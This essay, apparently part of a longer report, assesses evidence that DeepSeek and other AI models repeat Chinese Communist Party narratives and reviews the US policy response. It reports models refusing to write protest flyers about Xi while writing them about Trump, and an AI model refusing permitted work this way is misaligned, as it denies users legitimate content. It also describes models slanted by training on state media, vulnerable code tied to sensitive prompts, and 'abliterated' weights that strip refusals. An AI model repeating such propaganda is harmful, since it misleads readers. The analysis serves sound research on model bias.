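The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. In its brief *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham stressed how much DeepSeek had improved despite US export controls on advanced chips, and how close it had come to American models in science and mathematics. He concluded that the controls were too weak and should extend to chip design software. The brief covers DeepSeek's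 security flaws but not the narrative test.

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would bar executive agencies from using DeepSeek. The bill was introduced in February 2025 and, according to Policy Soup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, was still with the House Oversight committee in July 2026.

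In the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, Congress gave the Defense Department 30 days to issue guidance for removing AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using it on defence contracts without a waiver, according to AGORA. Another section of the act bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, although they can request exceptions. The order is dated 24 July 2026 and was made public in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

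DHS cited security concerns, warning that DeepSeek could pass sensitive data to China and that the models might contain malware, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, likewise called DeepSeek a tool to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He did not mention propaganda, although his committee had accused DeepSeek of it in April 2025. The narrative finding may have added to general distrust of DeepSeek, but nothing in these statements suggests that it was a deciding factor.

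Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push the party's narratives and spreading fast. "It's like Huawei on steroids," he said. The comparison fits the spread of the models better than their answers. Washington removed Huawei's equipment mainly because it feared spying and sabotage, which are different from slanted answers about Taiwan.

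DeepSeek and the Chinese government do not appear to have replied publicly to the narrative finding. DeepSeek did not respond to Semafor's July 2026 request for comment on a story about censorship in its models, and the Chinese embassy had no immediate comment on the DHS order.

### A claim that the slant is growing

The narrative scores had a larger role in *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report by Daniel Remler for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler (2026) calls CAISI's two reports "the strongest evidence" that Chinese models carry party ideology. The report also gives the scores for R1 and R1-0528, which NIST had left out of its September announcement. The table adds Ticong's figures for V3.1.

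| Model | Release | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |

Remler puts the American models between 1.4% and 3.6%. The six DeepSeek scores average 11.5%, about four times 2.9%, which supports reading NIST's headline figure as an average over all of them. Despite that average, the original R1 scored lower in English than any of the American models.

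Remler says the party's ideology goes deeper "with each new model generation". The rise from R1 to R1-0528 supports this, but Remler omits the score for V3.1, a newer, more capable model that scored less than half as much as R1-0528 in Chinese. Remler also cites Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which scored about 14%. Their scores show that the slant is not unique to DeepSeek, but they come from the expanded test, so they can't establish a trend.

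Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Those assessments would have to include the narrative test to show whether the slant is growing, and CAISI left that test out of its V4 Pro assessment in May.

### Hartford's objections

The most detailed attack on the evaluation came from the developer Eric Hartford, who called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes Dolphin, a series of "uncensored" models, which he discloses at the end of the essay. Developers like him depend on open-weight models, so he has a stake in keeping them respectable.

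Hartford mainly argues that weights running on a user's own machine send no data to China, and Remler agrees. But running the model locally does not address the slant in its narratives, which CAISI found when it ran the weights itself.

Hartford also considers the narrative finding unremarkable. He writes that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law will reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this "is not a security vulnerability". The scores for R1 and R1-0528 count against the first claim. DeepSeek released both models under the same law, yet the English score rose from 0.9% for R1 to 15.9% for R1-0528, so something in DeepSeek's training changed the result. A company that knew only the model's origin could not have predicted this increase without testing both versions.

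His argument about security is stronger. NIST listed the narratives separately from hijacking and jailbreaking, although it also warned that censorship might pose a risk to national security. A model can repeat a false claim about Tibet without exposing anybody's passwords. The best evidence of a connection, which Remler cites, comes from the security company CrowdStrike. It reported in November 2025 that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt contained topics that the party probably considers sensitive. If that result holds for other models, political training can damage work unrelated to politics. But CrowdStrike measured faulty code, and a high alignment score doesn't show that a model has the same problem.

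Hartford complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, which is true of the narrative benchmark. A comparable test might list misleading claims that the US government has promoted, such as those about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, and count how often GPT-5 and V3.1 repeat them. Even Remler grants that models trained on Western data reflect liberal assumptions about free expression and individual autonomy.

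The usual reply is that the White House had asked CAISI about Chinese talking points, and that a test for one government's claims can be accurate without covering another's. This defends the scores well, but it is a weaker defence of Lutnick's general warning about foreign AI. DeepSeek and OpenAI are both foreign to a buyer in Brazil, who would want models tested for both Chinese and American government claims.

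Hartford also objects to "secret benchmarks" that nobody can reproduce or verify. He is right that outsiders can't check CAISI's flags, but Huang and colleagues and SpeechMap both used their own questions and found that R1 leaned towards Beijing. Hartford invites readers to download the weights and watch their network traffic to confirm that no data leaves the machine. Those readers could also check for the lean themselves by asking the model about Taiwan.

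His last objection is that CAISI left out other open models. "Where's Llama? Mistral? Falcon?" he asks, and argues that open models in general have fewer safety layers than closed ones. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but it is unclear whether CAISI ran the narrative test on it. NIST did not name the "U.S. reference models" it compared with DeepSeek on narratives, and Remler attributes the low scores only to "models from OpenAI and Anthropic". GPT-5 was the only American model in the December test.

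A wider comparison would have been useful, but Hartford's reason for it applies to jailbreaking much more than to narratives. A lack of safety training may lead a model to give bomb-making instructions, but it does little to explain a claim that Taiwan has always been Chinese, which must have come from the model's training text or its developer.

### Are American models a neutral baseline?

A peer-reviewed study in *Nature*, which Osmonbekov (2026) described for Fortune in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, shows how training text can have this effect. The researchers used a version of Llama, one of the models Hartford asked about. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After they trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the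 original model nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 items described China as democratic and used the party's term "people's democracy".

Llama became pro-Beijing because it was trained on a fairly small amount of state media, not because its weights were open. American companies also train on text from the Chinese internet, so their models could have acquired some of the same slant. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of closed models, but several of these models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

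The researchers then put the same political questions to these models in Chinese and English and compared each pair of answers. The table shows how often the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the figures would be around 50%.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
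| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |

These percentages are much higher than the 1.4 to 3.6% that American models scored on CAISI's test, but they measure something different. The 88% for Claude Opus is the share of pairs in which its Chinese answer was at least somewhat more favorable to Beijing than its English one, not the share of its Chinese answers that repeated propaganda. An answer can be more favorable because it leaves out a criticism or uses a softer word, and neither would match a flag in CAISI's test, so the two results can both be right.

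The *Nature* researchers found the same tendency beyond China. Across 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English. This looks like a side effect of training on text produced by a country's media. Osmonbekov points out that nothing in the study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American company's model.

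The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, had issued a warning three months before CAISI published. It tested ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek-R1 on sensitive topics in English and simplified Chinese. All five sometimes gave answers that matched party propaganda or censorship, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1188*. That finding is compatible with CAISI's scores for American models, which were low but above zero.

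The slant in American models undermines the finding less than it might seem, because it affects only the ratio between their scores and DeepSeek's, not V3.1's 12%. If the American models had repeated no party claims, DeepSeek would have looked worse by comparison.

Refusals are a bigger problem for the baseline. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models, including DeepSeek, for political criticism of leaders and governments in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the researchers sent every request from Australia.

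The results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than the Opus 4 that CAISI used, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and once gave the reason that criticising government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

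A count of narratives would miss these refusals and could make Claude Sonnet 4 look entirely neutral. The Board asked for flyers, whereas CAISI asked questions, and a model that won't write a flyer against Xi may still describe his record accurately. But Remler's description of the American scores as a baseline for "uncensored" systems is too generous, because a model with a low score may still hold back criticism of Xi.

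### Products built on Chinese models

Whether a product built on a Chinese model also repeats the party's narratives depends on how the company built it. Two studies from the past year or so seem at first to disagree on this.

The China Media Project wrote the more pessimistic report, *Guided Intelligence*, though it is often credited to its funder, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built new models on top of Chinese ones. They looked for "information guidance", the party's policy of steering public opinion by choosing what people are told and what they are not. No company's models were completely free of it, and developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" it.

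Developers who remove a model's refusals may leave its bias in place. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, most people tested it with questions about Tiananmen Square, which it refused to answer. Developers then released "abliterated" versions, with weights altered to suppress refusals. Colville and colleagues report that these versions answered but still steered the reader towards the party's view. Developers of uncensored models, such as Hartford, may therefore produce models that repeat more propaganda because they never refuse.

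The study is qualitative, so it gives examples of guided answers but no rate to compare with CAISI's. "Completely free" is also a very demanding standard, and the *Nature* results suggest that GPT-4o and Claude Opus might well fail it too.

The more optimistic result comes from CTGT, a San Francisco AI company that used distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which either refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China. One DeepSeek model's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs was that there was no evidence they existed. The student's answer was that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026).

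CTGT paired each question about China with a similar one that did not mention it, and had models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge the answers. Albergotti gives the number of pairs as 152, but the extract from CTGT's report in the AI Incident Database gives 76, so 152 is probably the number of prompts. The teacher model's censorship gap between the two kinds of question was about 45 points, and the student model did not inherit it.

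CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, and its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, says fear of inherited censorship has made such firms hesitant to use models based on Chinese ones. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese models, but it would gain if customers came to trust models distilled from Chinese ones. The experiment also covers only one teacher model and one student model, and doesn't explain why the censorship didn't carry over.

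One likely reason is that the student never had DeepSeek's weights. A chart label in the AI Incident Database's extract suggests that CTGT built it on gpt-oss. If so, it started with what an American model had learned about Chinese politics. CTGT also designed it for financial reasoning, such as pricing options. Llama learned the party's language from thousands of political news items, and a student trained mostly on finance would have had far less chance to do so. A student trained on V4 Flash's answers about Xinjiang might behave quite differently.

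CTGT trained a different model that did not pick up the censorship. It did not remove censorship from a Chinese model, despite Albergotti's headline that censorship "can be undone". Colville and colleagues studied products built on Chinese weights, which already carry the slant, so someone has to remove it. The two results are therefore compatible. If CTGT's result holds up, a company that wants DeepSeek's abilities without its politics would do better to distil the model than to fine-tune it.

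Many companies fine-tune existing models. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models that developers created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, and CTGT's experiment is no reason for reassurance about such a product. Federal suppliers may have to avoid both methods with DeepSeek models, because the DHS order covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which might include a student model containing none of DeepSeek's weights.
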